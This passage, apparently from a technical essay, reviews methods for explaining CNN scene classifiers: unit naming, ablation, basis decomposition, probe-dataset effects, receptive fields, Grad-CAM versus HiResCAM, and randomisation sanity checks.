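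IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| ÷ Σₓ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|.

The bars denote the number of pixels, and the formula is the intersection over union (IoU) from the dining-room example, with the pixels added up over all images before dividing. The sums include only images with labels of the same type as c, because some Broden images have labels for textures but none for objects. If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. A unit that exceeds this threshold for several concepts is named after the one with the highest IoU.

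A threshold of 0.04 is low, but it has to be, partly because the mask's size is fixed. If every image in a dataset has object labels, each unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels. If walls cover 20% of the pixels, a unit that is active only on walls has an IoU of at most 0.5 ÷ 20, or 0.025. It can't qualify as a wall detector, and might be named after something smaller that hangs on walls. By the same arithmetic, a unit can qualify as a detector only for objects that cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. So if walls are missing from a list of unit names, that is weak evidence that the network ignores them.

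Bau and colleagues checked the names with human raters, using a network of the same type as Places-CNN. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written name that raters agreed with. For those units, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human names and 71% of the automatic ones. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. Some disagreements are differences in description, as with one unit that a person had called "horizontal lines" and whose automatic name was "crosswalk".

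### Whether single units are the right parts to name

Studying single units needs some justification, since the next layer receives weighted mixtures of them. If most mixtures matched an object as well as single units do, we would learn nothing special about how the network works from naming the units. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 maps of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. They used a rotation, which loses no information, so the next layer can be adjusted to keep the network's outputs exactly the same. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

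Single units are thus much easier to name than random mixtures of units. But the experiment also shows that two networks can have the same decision rule while one has many nameable units and the other has few. Unit names describe how a network stores its information and can help researchers find its decision rule.

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) presents a way to find, without annotations, mixtures of units that are more interpretable than single units. These mixtures were more interpretable by one of the paper's two measures than mixtures found with annotations, but significantly less interpretable by the other.

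Many units also respond to more than one thing, and giving each unit only its best label hides this. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that most units respond to several concepts, sometimes unrelated ones, and that IoU tends to miss the secondary ones. Suppose half of a unit's mask lies on lamps and half on vases. When the method scores the unit for lamps, the half on vases counts as an error, and vice versa. Massidda and Bacciu instead divide the overlap by the concept's area alone, which is the "share of the object" rule from the dining-room example. This gave them more concepts per layer. With either measure, the number of concepts depended heavily on the threshold, so a statement such as "the network detects 50 objects" means little without the threshold.

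### Removing units

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) named the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Places365, before switching units off to test whether they mattered. They used a variant of Network Dissection that keeps the top 1% of activations and takes its object outlines from a segmentation model. The units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The segmentation model's average IoU on objects was only 23.4%, so some names may reflect its mistakes.

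One unit responded to airplanes, although the training labels contain only places such as "airfield" and "hangar". Its IoU was just 9.0%. The authors tested it on ImageNet, whose images the network had never seen, by predicting "airplane" whenever the unit's highest activation passed a set value. This separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So a unit with a low IoU can still be a good indicator of whether an image contains the object.

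The authors removed a unit by setting its activations to zero, without retraining the network. For each scene category, they measured how accurately the network told that category from all the others, giving equal weight to accuracy on images of the category and accuracy on all other images. A network that recognised 63% of ski resorts and never mistook another scene for one would score about 81%. They ranked the units by how much removing each one alone lowered this accuracy on training images, then removed groups of units and tested the network on separate images.

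For "ski resort", the four most important units had the names snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing those four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing more units gave these results:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 categories (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

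The other categories showed the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a category lowered accuracy on that category to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. An earlier study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), found that removing even one unit can sharply lower accuracy on some categories while hardly affecting overall accuracy.

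This evidence is stronger than the correlations of 2014 because removing units intervenes on the network. It shows that recognising ski resorts depends on a small set of units. Those units also help the network recognise other scenes. Removing them lowered overall accuracy from 53.3% to 52.6%, a loss of about 250 correct answers across the 36,500 test photographs. Only 100 of the test photographs show ski resorts, so most of the lost answers were in other categories. Snow and mountains are presumably evidence for several kinds of outdoor scene.

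The accuracy figures don't depend on the units' names, because the authors chose the 20 units by how much damage removing them did. The figures would be the same if none of the units matched an object. The result is connected to objects because the names of the top units suit the category. Across the whole layer, units that were among the four most important for many categories matched their concepts more closely than units that were important for one category or none. Some of the evidence specific to a single category may therefore be in units that lack a good name. A direct test of the names would compare the effect of removing a "snow" unit with that of removing an equally active unit that matches no concept.

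A unit can also influence the network's answer when the object it is named after is absent. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort by a tiny amount, invisible to people but calculated to make the network answer "bedroom". Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, people's heads and sofas, in parts of the picture that contained no such objects. Across 1,000 images altered in this way, the units that changed most were those that removal had identified as important for the old category or the new one. Removing the "snow" unit therefore shows that the network needs that unit's output, but removing the snow from a photograph could have a larger or smaller effect.

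### How much of a class score objects account for

Even if every name were correct, a list of named units might cover only a small part of what determines the score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, measured the part that is left over. In a network with global average pooling, let w(c) be the list of unit weights for category c. For each of 660 objects and parts in Broden, the authors trained a linear classifier to detect the object from the unit activations at a location. After rescaling, the weights of that classifier form a list q(o) of the same length as w(c). They then wrote the category's list as a sum of object lists and a remainder r, called the residual:

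w(c) = s₁ · q(o₁) + … + sₙ · q(oₙ) + r.

The procedure adds one object at a time, choosing the one that leaves the smallest residual, and allows only positive coefficients s. Multiplying each term by an image's pooled activations gives the contribution of each object and of the residual, and these contributions add up to the class score. Each object also gets its own map, and the object maps and the residual's map add up to the CAM.

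The split depends on which objects are available, even when the network stays the same. Suppose a network has two units, the weights for "bedroom" are (3, 4), and a photograph has pooled activations of 2 and 1. The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the only object available is "bed", with the list (1, 0), its coefficient is 3 and the residual is (0, 4), so the bed contributes 6 points and the residual 4. If "headboard" is added, with the list (0.6, 0.8), the procedure picks it first, because five times this list is exactly (3, 4). The headboard then gets all 10 points and the bed gets none.

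In a real photograph of a living room, walls contributed 24.8% of the score, sofas 9.3% and tables 6.25%, and the residual was 40.2%. Walls ranked first here but did not appear in the SUN ranking by overlap for dining rooms or bathrooms. The two methods can therefore rank the same object very differently, though one photograph isn't enough to show that walls matter generally. For a topiary garden, hedges contributed the most, at 21.0%, and the residual was 46.0%. The list also included "tail" and "sheep", perhaps because gardeners often clip hedges into the shapes of animals.

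The average residual across all scene categories of a ResNet50 was 65.9%, so 660 objects and parts left about two thirds unexplained. Zhou and colleagues add that even a vast vocabulary might not bring the residual to zero, because decisions may depend on visual features that match no natural human concept.

The explained third can also be read in more than one way. VGG-16 correctly labelled one photograph "crosswalk" with a contribution from "airplane", and the authors suggest it may have been right for the wrong reasons. But a classifier trained to find airplanes may partly learn to find the paved ground around them, in which case the network was responding to pavement. Crowd workers who compared explanations found the paper's more reasonable, on average, than those from CAM, Grad-CAM or Network Dissection. This comparison measures how plausible an explanation seems to a person, and an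 explanation can seem plausible even if it describes a rule the network doesn't follow.

### Imitating the network with a list of objects

Another way to measure the share is to check how often a list of the objects in a photograph is enough to predict the network's answer. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recorded which of 112 objects and parts were present in thousands of ADE20K photographs. They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict a ResNet18's answers, right or wrong, from these records alone.

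How well the objects matched the network's answers depended on how fine the categories were. With the 365 categories grouped into indoor and outdoor, six objects (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough to match 95.7% of the answers. With 16 groups, such as "home or hotel" and "workplace", 29 objects matched only 46.2%. Not all of this shortfall is due to the object vocabulary. A linear classifier fitted to the network's own features on the same photographs, which gives a practical upper limit, matched 97.7% of the answers with two groups and 78.0% with 16.

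The imitation matched 46.2% of the network's answers overall, but the rate varied widely between groups. It matched 99.0% of the "home or hotel" answers and none of the answers for seven of the 16 groups, including indoor sports and industrial sites. ADE20K has many more photographs of homes than of some other places, so a more balanced collection could give a quite different total.

To fill the gap, the researchers added a few unlabelled features, each a weighted mixture of the network's units. Four of these raised the match to over 70%, and eight raised it to over 75%, close to the limit. Some of the features seem to represent things the 112 labels don't cover. For example, the images that most activated one feature showed castle-like buildings. So part of what an object list leaves out may be fairly simple and something people could name if they looked. But the researchers warn against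 treating a small remainder as unimportant.

These percentages can't be set beside the 65.9% from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which measures a leftover part of the network's computation and not a share of matching answers. (A footnote in *ELUDE* cites the 65.9% as the share that the earlier method explains, but Zhou and colleagues report it as the residual.)

A list of objects can also predict a network's answers without revealing the rule the network uses. If a network judged only the colour of the light, a list containing "sky" and "ceiling" could still predict its answers almost perfectly, because outdoor photographs usually show sky and indoor photographs usually show a ceiling. The method finds objects that are diagnostic of the network's answers, just as Greene's counts found objects that are diagnostic of the true categories.

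Named units can carry more information than their names suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined a bird classifier trained to predict 112 named attributes, such as the colours of body parts, and to choose the species from those predictions. The birds' true attributes reproduced only 29.4% of the classifier's answers, probably because each attribute unit holds a continuous value rather than a yes or no, and the network uses the extra detail. Similarly, a "lamp" unit's activation could vary with the type of room around the lamp.

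### How the annotated dataset changes the answer

All these methods need a probe dataset, the annotated images that researchers run through the network to find out what its parts respond to. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They applied the same methods to one ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, where animals and vehicles are more common.

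Of 123 units named with Network Dissection, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. The table shows five of the units, with the IoU for each name.

| Unit | Name from ADE20K | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.08) | Potted plant (0.19) |
| 318 | Computer (0.08) | TV (0.25) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.07) | Horse (0.17) |
| 257 | Tent (0.04) | Bus (0.28) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

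The first two units have similar names in both columns, and a computer and a TV could easily share a screen detector, but the names of the other three units aren't similar. The authors found that a name from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, too low to count as a second label, so units that respond to several things could explain only some of the differences. They suspect that the names differ because the datasets differ in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images.

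Explanations of whole categories also changed with the probe dataset. The authors fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's answer from the objects present, and listed the five objects with the largest coefficients. For "bedroom", ADE20K gave bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind, while Pascal gave bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes. Only the bed is on both lists. Dogs were important for "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20K. The network was the same throughout, so at most one of two conflicting lists can be correct, and possibly neither is. The authors recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, which makes ADE20K and SUN better choices than Pascal for a network trained on Places.

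The same paper questions whether networks could be using some of the listed objects. A network that recognises bathrooms by their toilets must be able to detect toilets at least about as well as it recognises bathrooms. The authors trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's features. They then compared the concepts with the scene categories on average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks true examples first, adjusting for how common each item was. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five objects that Interpretable Basis Decomposition used to explain it, which ranged from toilet at 39.9% to screen door at 9.6%.

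The comparison is somewhat biased against objects. The whole network was trained to recognize scene categories, with nearly 5,000 photographs of each, while each object had only a linear classifier on top of features learned for another task. This difference could easily explain the gap between 43.3% and 39.9%, but the network is unlikely to rely on screen doors, which scored 9.6%. They are more likely on the list because they appear in the same photographs as something else that the network responds to.

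Long lists are also of limited use to readers. In an experiment with 125 crowd workers, people found 71.7% of the listed objects that were in a picture when the list had 8 entries, but only 56.8% when it had 32. They were right about 64% of the time when they used the lists to guess which of four categories the network had chosen, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only ten example images for each category.

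### What a vocabulary of objects omits

Texture is the most obvious omission from an object ranking, and the easiest to repair. Broden includes materials, textures and colours, and VGG-16's last convolutional layer had 20 such concepts alongside its 51 object classes. An object ranking leaves out all 20. If a unit responds to wood grain, the ranking will list tables, floors or cabinets instead, depending on which are wooden in the annotated images.

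Lists of the objects present also leave out their number, size and position. One chair and forty chairs give the same entry, although the difference could distinguish a study from a lecture hall. Greene's classifier can identify many scenes from such information without any object names. A network's architecture determines how much of this information it can use. With global average pooling, an activation contributes equally to the score from any cell, so the network can use position only as far as its units capture it, within their receptive fields and at the image's edges. Places-CNN and VGG-16 have separate weights for each position in their later layers, so they can respond to a bed differently depending on where it is in the image.

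Relations between objects are harder to include because most of these methods add up a separate contribution for each object, so a road has the same effect whether it runs past mountains or warehouses. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos, Fong and colleagues, 2020) presents a network that avoids this when rating the beauty of landscapes. The network first predicts 102 named attributes, then combines them into groups by multiplication, so that a group counts only if all its members are present. "Road" can then raise the rating in one group and lower it in another. This network was designed to form such groups, whereas finding them in an ordinary scene classifier requires searching through a very large number of possible combinations.

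The absence of an object can also be evidence, though a saliency map can't highlight it. Interpretable Basis Decomposition excludes such evidence by allowing only positive coefficients, on the grounds that people find negations harder to understand. The linear formulas of Ramaswamy and colleagues include it. In one formula for "bedroom", with 37 objects, the bed has a coefficient of +4.2, the coffee table −1.5 and the sofa −1.3, which all make sense. The sky has +1.3, although it counted against a bedroom in Greene's data. Each coefficient gives an object's effect when the other 36 stay fixed, and among rooms with a bed and a window, visible sky may well go with bedrooms. The sign of a coefficient can therefore depend on which other objects the annotators labeled.

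## Does the highlighted region contain what produced the score?

In an object ranking, an object gets credit when it lies under the high part of a saliency map. In a class activation map, the values of the grid cells add up to the class score, so each cell's contribution is known exactly. But attributing that contribution to the object under the cell is an assumption. A cell's activations depend on a wide area of the image, so the object that caused them may be next to the cell.

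### How much of the image affects one cell

Each layer of a convolutional network widens the receptive field. Suppose the cells of one layer have fields r pixels wide and lie d pixels apart in the image. A filter in the next layer that spans k of those cells has a field of width

r + (k − 1) · d.

In Places-CNN, the cells of the third convolutional layer have receptive fields 99 pixels wide and lie 16 pixels apart. The next layer's filters span three cells, so its fields are 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 pixels wide. Pooling doubles the distance between cells, so every later layer widens the field faster.

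This formula gives the maximum, or theoretical, width. The table compares it with the width that Zhou and colleagues measured by occlusion.

| Layer of Places-CNN | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured width (pixels) | Measured ÷ theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 94% |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 56% |
| Third convolutional | 99 | 52.1 | 53% |
| Fourth convolutional | 131 | 60.0 | 46% |
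| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 37% |

The measured width is smaller than the theoretical width in later layers, partly because a pixel at the edge of the field reaches the cell through far fewer combinations of filters than a pixel in the middle. The 72-pixel width is an average, with a spread of 20 pixels either way. It may also be an underestimate, because hiding an 11-pixel patch of a large object may barely change the activation.

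Even at 72 pixels, the field is much wider than the area the cell seems to represent. Cells in the last pooling layer are 32 pixels apart, so the measured fields of two neighbouring cells overlap by more than half.

Enlarging the activation map to the size of the photograph makes it look more precise than it is. Interpolation turns a grid of 6 × 6 or 14 × 14 cells into smooth patches that seem to follow the objects in the photograph, but it adds no information. The enlarged map also shows each cell's value directly over the cell's position, even if the cause was elsewhere in the photograph.

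In a standard vision transformer the problem starts earlier, because attention lets every token draw on every patch from the first layer. The theoretical receptive field is therefore the whole image at every layer.

### A lamp beside a bed

Suppose a photograph shows a bed and a lamp, with the centre of the lamp 20 pixels from the headboard. A cell centred on the lamp has a measured field that extends 36 pixels to each side, so it includes a strip of headboard 16 pixels wide. One unit in the network detects headboards and has a weight of 2 for "bedroom", and no unit responds to lamps.

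The headboard unit has an activation of 6 in the cell over the headboard and 3 in the cell over the lamp, so the CAM is 12 in the first cell and 6 in the second. Both values are above the threshold of 20% of the maximum, so both cells belong to the highlighted region. The region may cover the whole lamp but only the top third of the bed. Ranking objects by the share covered would then put the lamp far above the bed, even though removing the lamp would not change the score.

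Using more photographs doesn't solve the problem, because averaging only removes errors that vary from one photograph to the next. Lamps stand beside beds in many bedrooms, so the lamp wrongly gets the credit each time. This error is most likely for small objects with a fixed place next to something the network does use, such as a faucet on a sink.

### Highlighting pixels that cannot affect the output

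Grad-CAM can also fail at the step from the score to the cell. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated this with a network that cannot use the bottom of any image. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left a final grid of 14 × 14 cells. They then fixed at zero all weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the next layer. The fields of the remaining five rows reach down to row 170 of the image's 224 pixel rows, so the bottom 54 rows, 24% of the image, have no effect on the output.

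The restricted network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

The researchers built two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unusable strip. For the first set, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on another. They then computed saliency maps with eight methods and measured how much of each map fell in the strip:

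μ = 100 × √(sum of squared values in the strip) ÷ √(sum of squared values in the whole map).

A correct map scores 0, and a uniform map would score 49, the square root of the strip's share of the image.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
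| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Most of the methods favoured the animal that the network could use, since they scored well below 49. But seven of the eight gave some credit to the other animal, and Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map. The images were a hard test because each had an animal in the strip. A strip of bare floor would probably have received less credit.

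Grad-CAM makes this error because it gives each unit a single weight for its whole map. A unit that detects fur gets a positive weight because its activations in the top five rows raise the score. Grad-CAM then applies the same weight to the unit's activations in the bottom nine rows, although those don't affect the score.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network before training. It has one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one final layer, in which the weights for the lower half of the image are zero. The remaining weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each unit's Grad-CAM weight α(k) is an average of such draws, so it is also normal with mean zero. The same holds for the weighted sum in any cell i,

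Σₖ α(k) · f(k, i),

even if i is in the unusable half. Its standard deviation D(i) is proportional to √(Σₖ f(k, i)²). Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, which leaves only the positive half of the bell curve, with an average of D(i)/√(2π), or about 0.4 · D(i). This is above zero wherever any unit is active. Before training, then, Grad-CAM should on average highlight every part of the image where there is activity, used or unused. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so the case against Grad-CAM in practice depends on the experiment.

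This error doesn't affect rankings from networks with global average pooling, because each unit in those networks has a single weight. The SUN ranking and the ResNet18 maps in the comparison of Tokyo and Pittsburgh therefore don't have it. The VGG11 maps in that comparison could have it if the network had its usual fully connected layers, and so could Grad-CAM maps of Places-CNN.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

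The one method that scored zero came from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

H(c, i) = Σₖ ∂s(c)/∂f(k, i) · f(k, i).

Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 in the left half of an image and 4 in the right half. The network's last layer multiplies the left activation by 3 and the right one by −1, so the left half adds 6 to the category's score and the right half subtracts 4. HiResCAM's map shows these values. Grad-CAM instead multiplies both activations by the average weight, 1, so its map is 2 on the left and 4 on the right, with the higher value over the half that lowered the category's score.

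For a convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, the gradients at the last convolutional layer are the fully connected layer's weights. The values of H then add up to the class score, apart from the constant b(c), as a CAM's do. In a network with global average pooling, HiResCAM and CAM give the same map up to scale. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as Places-CNN and VGG-16. HiResCAM still gave zeros in the test above because the weights from the bottom rows were zero, which made their gradients zero as well.

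The guarantee also applies to cells, not pixels. In the restricted network, HiResCAM's enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no effect on the output. The 37% in between could still change the score because it lay in the receptive fields of cells higher up. A bed in that band might be the main reason for the answer "bedroom", but an object ranking would give it no credit. HiResCAM therefore corrects Grad-CAM's error but does not solve the lamp problem.

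HiResCAM can make a ranking look worse. Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling at the end and compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on Pascal images. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the annotated objects slightly better, with an average intersection over union of 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% for ResNet-34, and 29.4% against 28.9% for DenseNet-121. Crowd workers who saw 250 pairs of maps usually judged Grad-CAM's to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For one image labelled "potted plant", Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the picture that had raised the score.

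A close fit between map and object is therefore poor evidence that the map is correct. Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never grade explanations by their overlap with objects, because a network that recognises trains by their tracks should produce maps that are high over the tracks. They also claim that only a mathematical proof can establish that a method is faithful to a network. That seems too strong, since experiments with the restricted VGG-16 exposed errors, and tests with planted rules can too. But their objection to using overlap does apply to any argument that an object ranking must be right because it lists sensible objects.

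### Randomising the network

A saliency map could also look sensible because it depends mostly on the photograph and hardly on the network. An edge detector is an extreme case, since it traces the outlines of a bed without using the network at all. Someone who expected the bed to matter might still accept the result as an explanation of the bedroom score.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. A method that explains what a network has learned should give very different maps for the original network and the altered one.

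Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from the two failing methods stayed nearly the same however many layers had random weights. An object ranking based on such maps would mostly list objects with sharp edges.

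Two other methods gave mixed results. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients does something similar over a series of dimmed copies of the image. After randomisation, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero if the researchers kept the signs of the values. If they ignored the signs, it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. This outline comes from the pixel values, because on a black background the product is zero whatever the gradient is.

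Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two images, its maps for the largest network changed as little as those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because a coarse, smooth map has little local pattern to lose. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it is high in the right places. Grad-CAM passed even though it can highlight pixels that have no effect on the output.

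Later papers questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map from an untrained network may well highlight it too. Similar maps from trained and untrained networks would then reflect the task rather than a flaw in the method. They designed tasks in which this couldn't happen, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on them. In one task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a chosen group of five categories determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with a trained network but both photographs with an untrained one. The evidence is example maps without measurements, but these images are closer to a scene with many objects than a single digit is.

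In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections. The first is that noisy maps score well on the test. SSIM falls as the covariance between two maps falls, so a method that produced random dots would get one of the best scores. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their success.

The second objection is that a correct map should not change completely when only the later layers are randomised. The earlier layers still produce large activations in some places and small ones in others, and the large ones tend to dominate regardless of the later weights. If the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, a formula from Binder and colleagues gives a probability of at most about 3% that the group with smaller activations contributes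 more to a positive sum. Many modern networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer can leave the class scores largely unchanged.

In their own experiments, Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but was clearly better than plain gradients at finding areas that lowered the class score when blurred. They reasonably conclude that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Methods can also be modified to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made Gradient × Input much more sensitive to randomisation by letting the categories compete for each pixel. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation on images, so the test did little to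 distinguish between them.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the parameter randomisation test to HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable, and found low correlations between its maps before and after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. If Binder and colleagues are right, the low correlations show only that the maps depend on the model's weights.

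Researchers could apply the same test to an object ranking by randomising the scene classifier, recomputing the maps for the same photographs and ranking the objects again. If beds and lamps still came first for bedrooms, much of the original ranking would come from the photographs and the method, since the randomised classifier would contain no learned information about bedrooms.

### The image centre and the edges of objects

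Photographers tend to put the main object near the middle of the picture, and saliency maps are often high there too. López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition*, describe widely used networks as biased towards the image centre, probably because of their initial training on ImageNet. In their example, a photograph of a kitchen, the CAM of a network that used the colour image was high in the centre. The CAM of a second network, which received only a map of the object classes, was high mainly over the oven. A network that combined both inputs also highlighted the stove and a cabinet. One photograph can't show how large or how common the bias is, and the object in the middle is sometimes the best evidence of the scene class.

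The architecture also contributes. By the layer arithmetic above, a central pixel lies within the theoretical receptive fields of all 36 cells in Places-CNN's last pooling layer, while a corner pixel lies within those of only nine. Central objects can therefore affect the score through more cells.

A simple control is to lay each map over a different photograph of the same category. Suppose tables make up 40% of the highlighted region in dining rooms with the correct maps and 35% with swapped ones. Most of that 40% then comes from where tables usually are in the picture. This control can understate how much a network uses tables, because a network that uses them will also have maps that are high where tables usually are.

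Errors at the edges of objects most affect small objects, such as the chandelier in the dining-room example. If a region that matches an object shifts sideways by 16 pixels, the width of one cell in the restricted VGG-16, it still covers 90% of a bed 160 pixels wide but only half of a lamp 32 pixels wide. The object outlines are also uncertain, because annotators must decide where a blanket ends and the bed begins, and segmentation models often blur such borders.

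### Reducing the errors

A finer grid places the map's values more precisely but doesn't narrow the receptive fields. The restricted VGG-16 had a fairly fine grid of 14 × 14 cells, but its top five rows, which seem to cover 80 rows of pixels, drew on 170 rows.

Smaller receptive fields address the cause directly. A researcher can take the map from an earlier layer. In Places-CNN, the third convolutional layer has a measured field of 52 pixels instead of 72. HiResCAM's guarantee would no longer apply, however, because it holds only at the last convolutional layer. The researcher could also build a new classifier whose final cells have small fields. Its highlighted regions would be more trustworthy, but they would describe the new classifier rather than the one the researcher set out to explain.

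Wider margins around the annotations include values that landed just outside the right object, but they also include values from neighbouring objects. A margin of 16 pixels around a lamp 32 pixels wide and high quadruples its area. Margins are more useful for listing candidate objects. With a margin of 36 pixels, half the measured field, the cell over the lamp would count as evidence for "lamp or headboard", and the map can't support a more specific claim.

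A researcher can choose between the candidates by repeating the occlusion procedure, covering the lamp and the headboard in turn and recording how the cell's CAM value changes each time. Covering one annotated object at a time requires about 20 copies of an average ADE20K photograph, far fewer than moving a small patch over the whole image.

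## Can a saliency map predict how the network treats a changed scene?

If researchers solved the lamp problem, every value in a saliency map would lie over the object that caused it, and the map would show how one photograph got its class score. But whether the network uses the bed depends on how it would score the same bedroom without the bed, and a correct map of the original photograph may not show that.

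### The same answers with a different map

Even for an unedited photograph, a network's answers don't determine its CAM. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, work out what this means for CAMs. If a researcher adds a number v(k) to unit k's weight for every category, each map becomes

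M′(c, i) = M(c, i) + Σₖ v(k) · f(k, i).

The added term is the same for every category, so it adds the same map to each category's map and raises every score by the same amount.

Suppose a photograph shows only a table and a wall, and the network chooses between "dining room" and "kitchen". One unit is active only on the wall, with activations that sum to 1. Adding 4 to its weight for both categories has this effect:

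| | Table | Wall | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining room, original | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Kitchen, original | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dining room, shifted | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Kitchen, shifted | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The gap between the scores stays at 2, so the probability of "dining room" is 88% in both versions, but the top object for "dining room" changes from the table to the wall. The two networks also give the same probabilities for every other image, including edited ones, so they have the same decision rule despite their different object rankings.

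A shift can also hide an object. If a unit is active only on the table, again with a total of 1, subtracting 4 from its weights gives maps of (−1, 1) and (−3, 1). A method that discards negative values, such as Grad-CAM, would then leave the table blank.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a numerical check of this invariance on 1,000 random sets of 32 activations, with ten classes and 100 rewritten final layers. Each rewriting combined a common shift with a reversible remixing of the units, and no probability changed by more than rounding error. Remixing alone does not change the CAM, because the new weights compensate in every cell, but the units can lose their names, as they did in Bau and colleagues' rotation. A common shift changes the CAM but not the units or their names.

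Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used such a shift to mislead Grad-CAM. They took a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet, summed the activations in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, and added ten times this sum to every class score. The network's final outputs didn't change, but its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the top left corner, whether the category was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Further training would not remove the added connection, because the connection doesn't affect the network's errors. In a network with global average pooling, changing the output weights can't produce this exact map. Each weight applies to a unit's whole map, so the common map has to be a weighted sum of unit maps.

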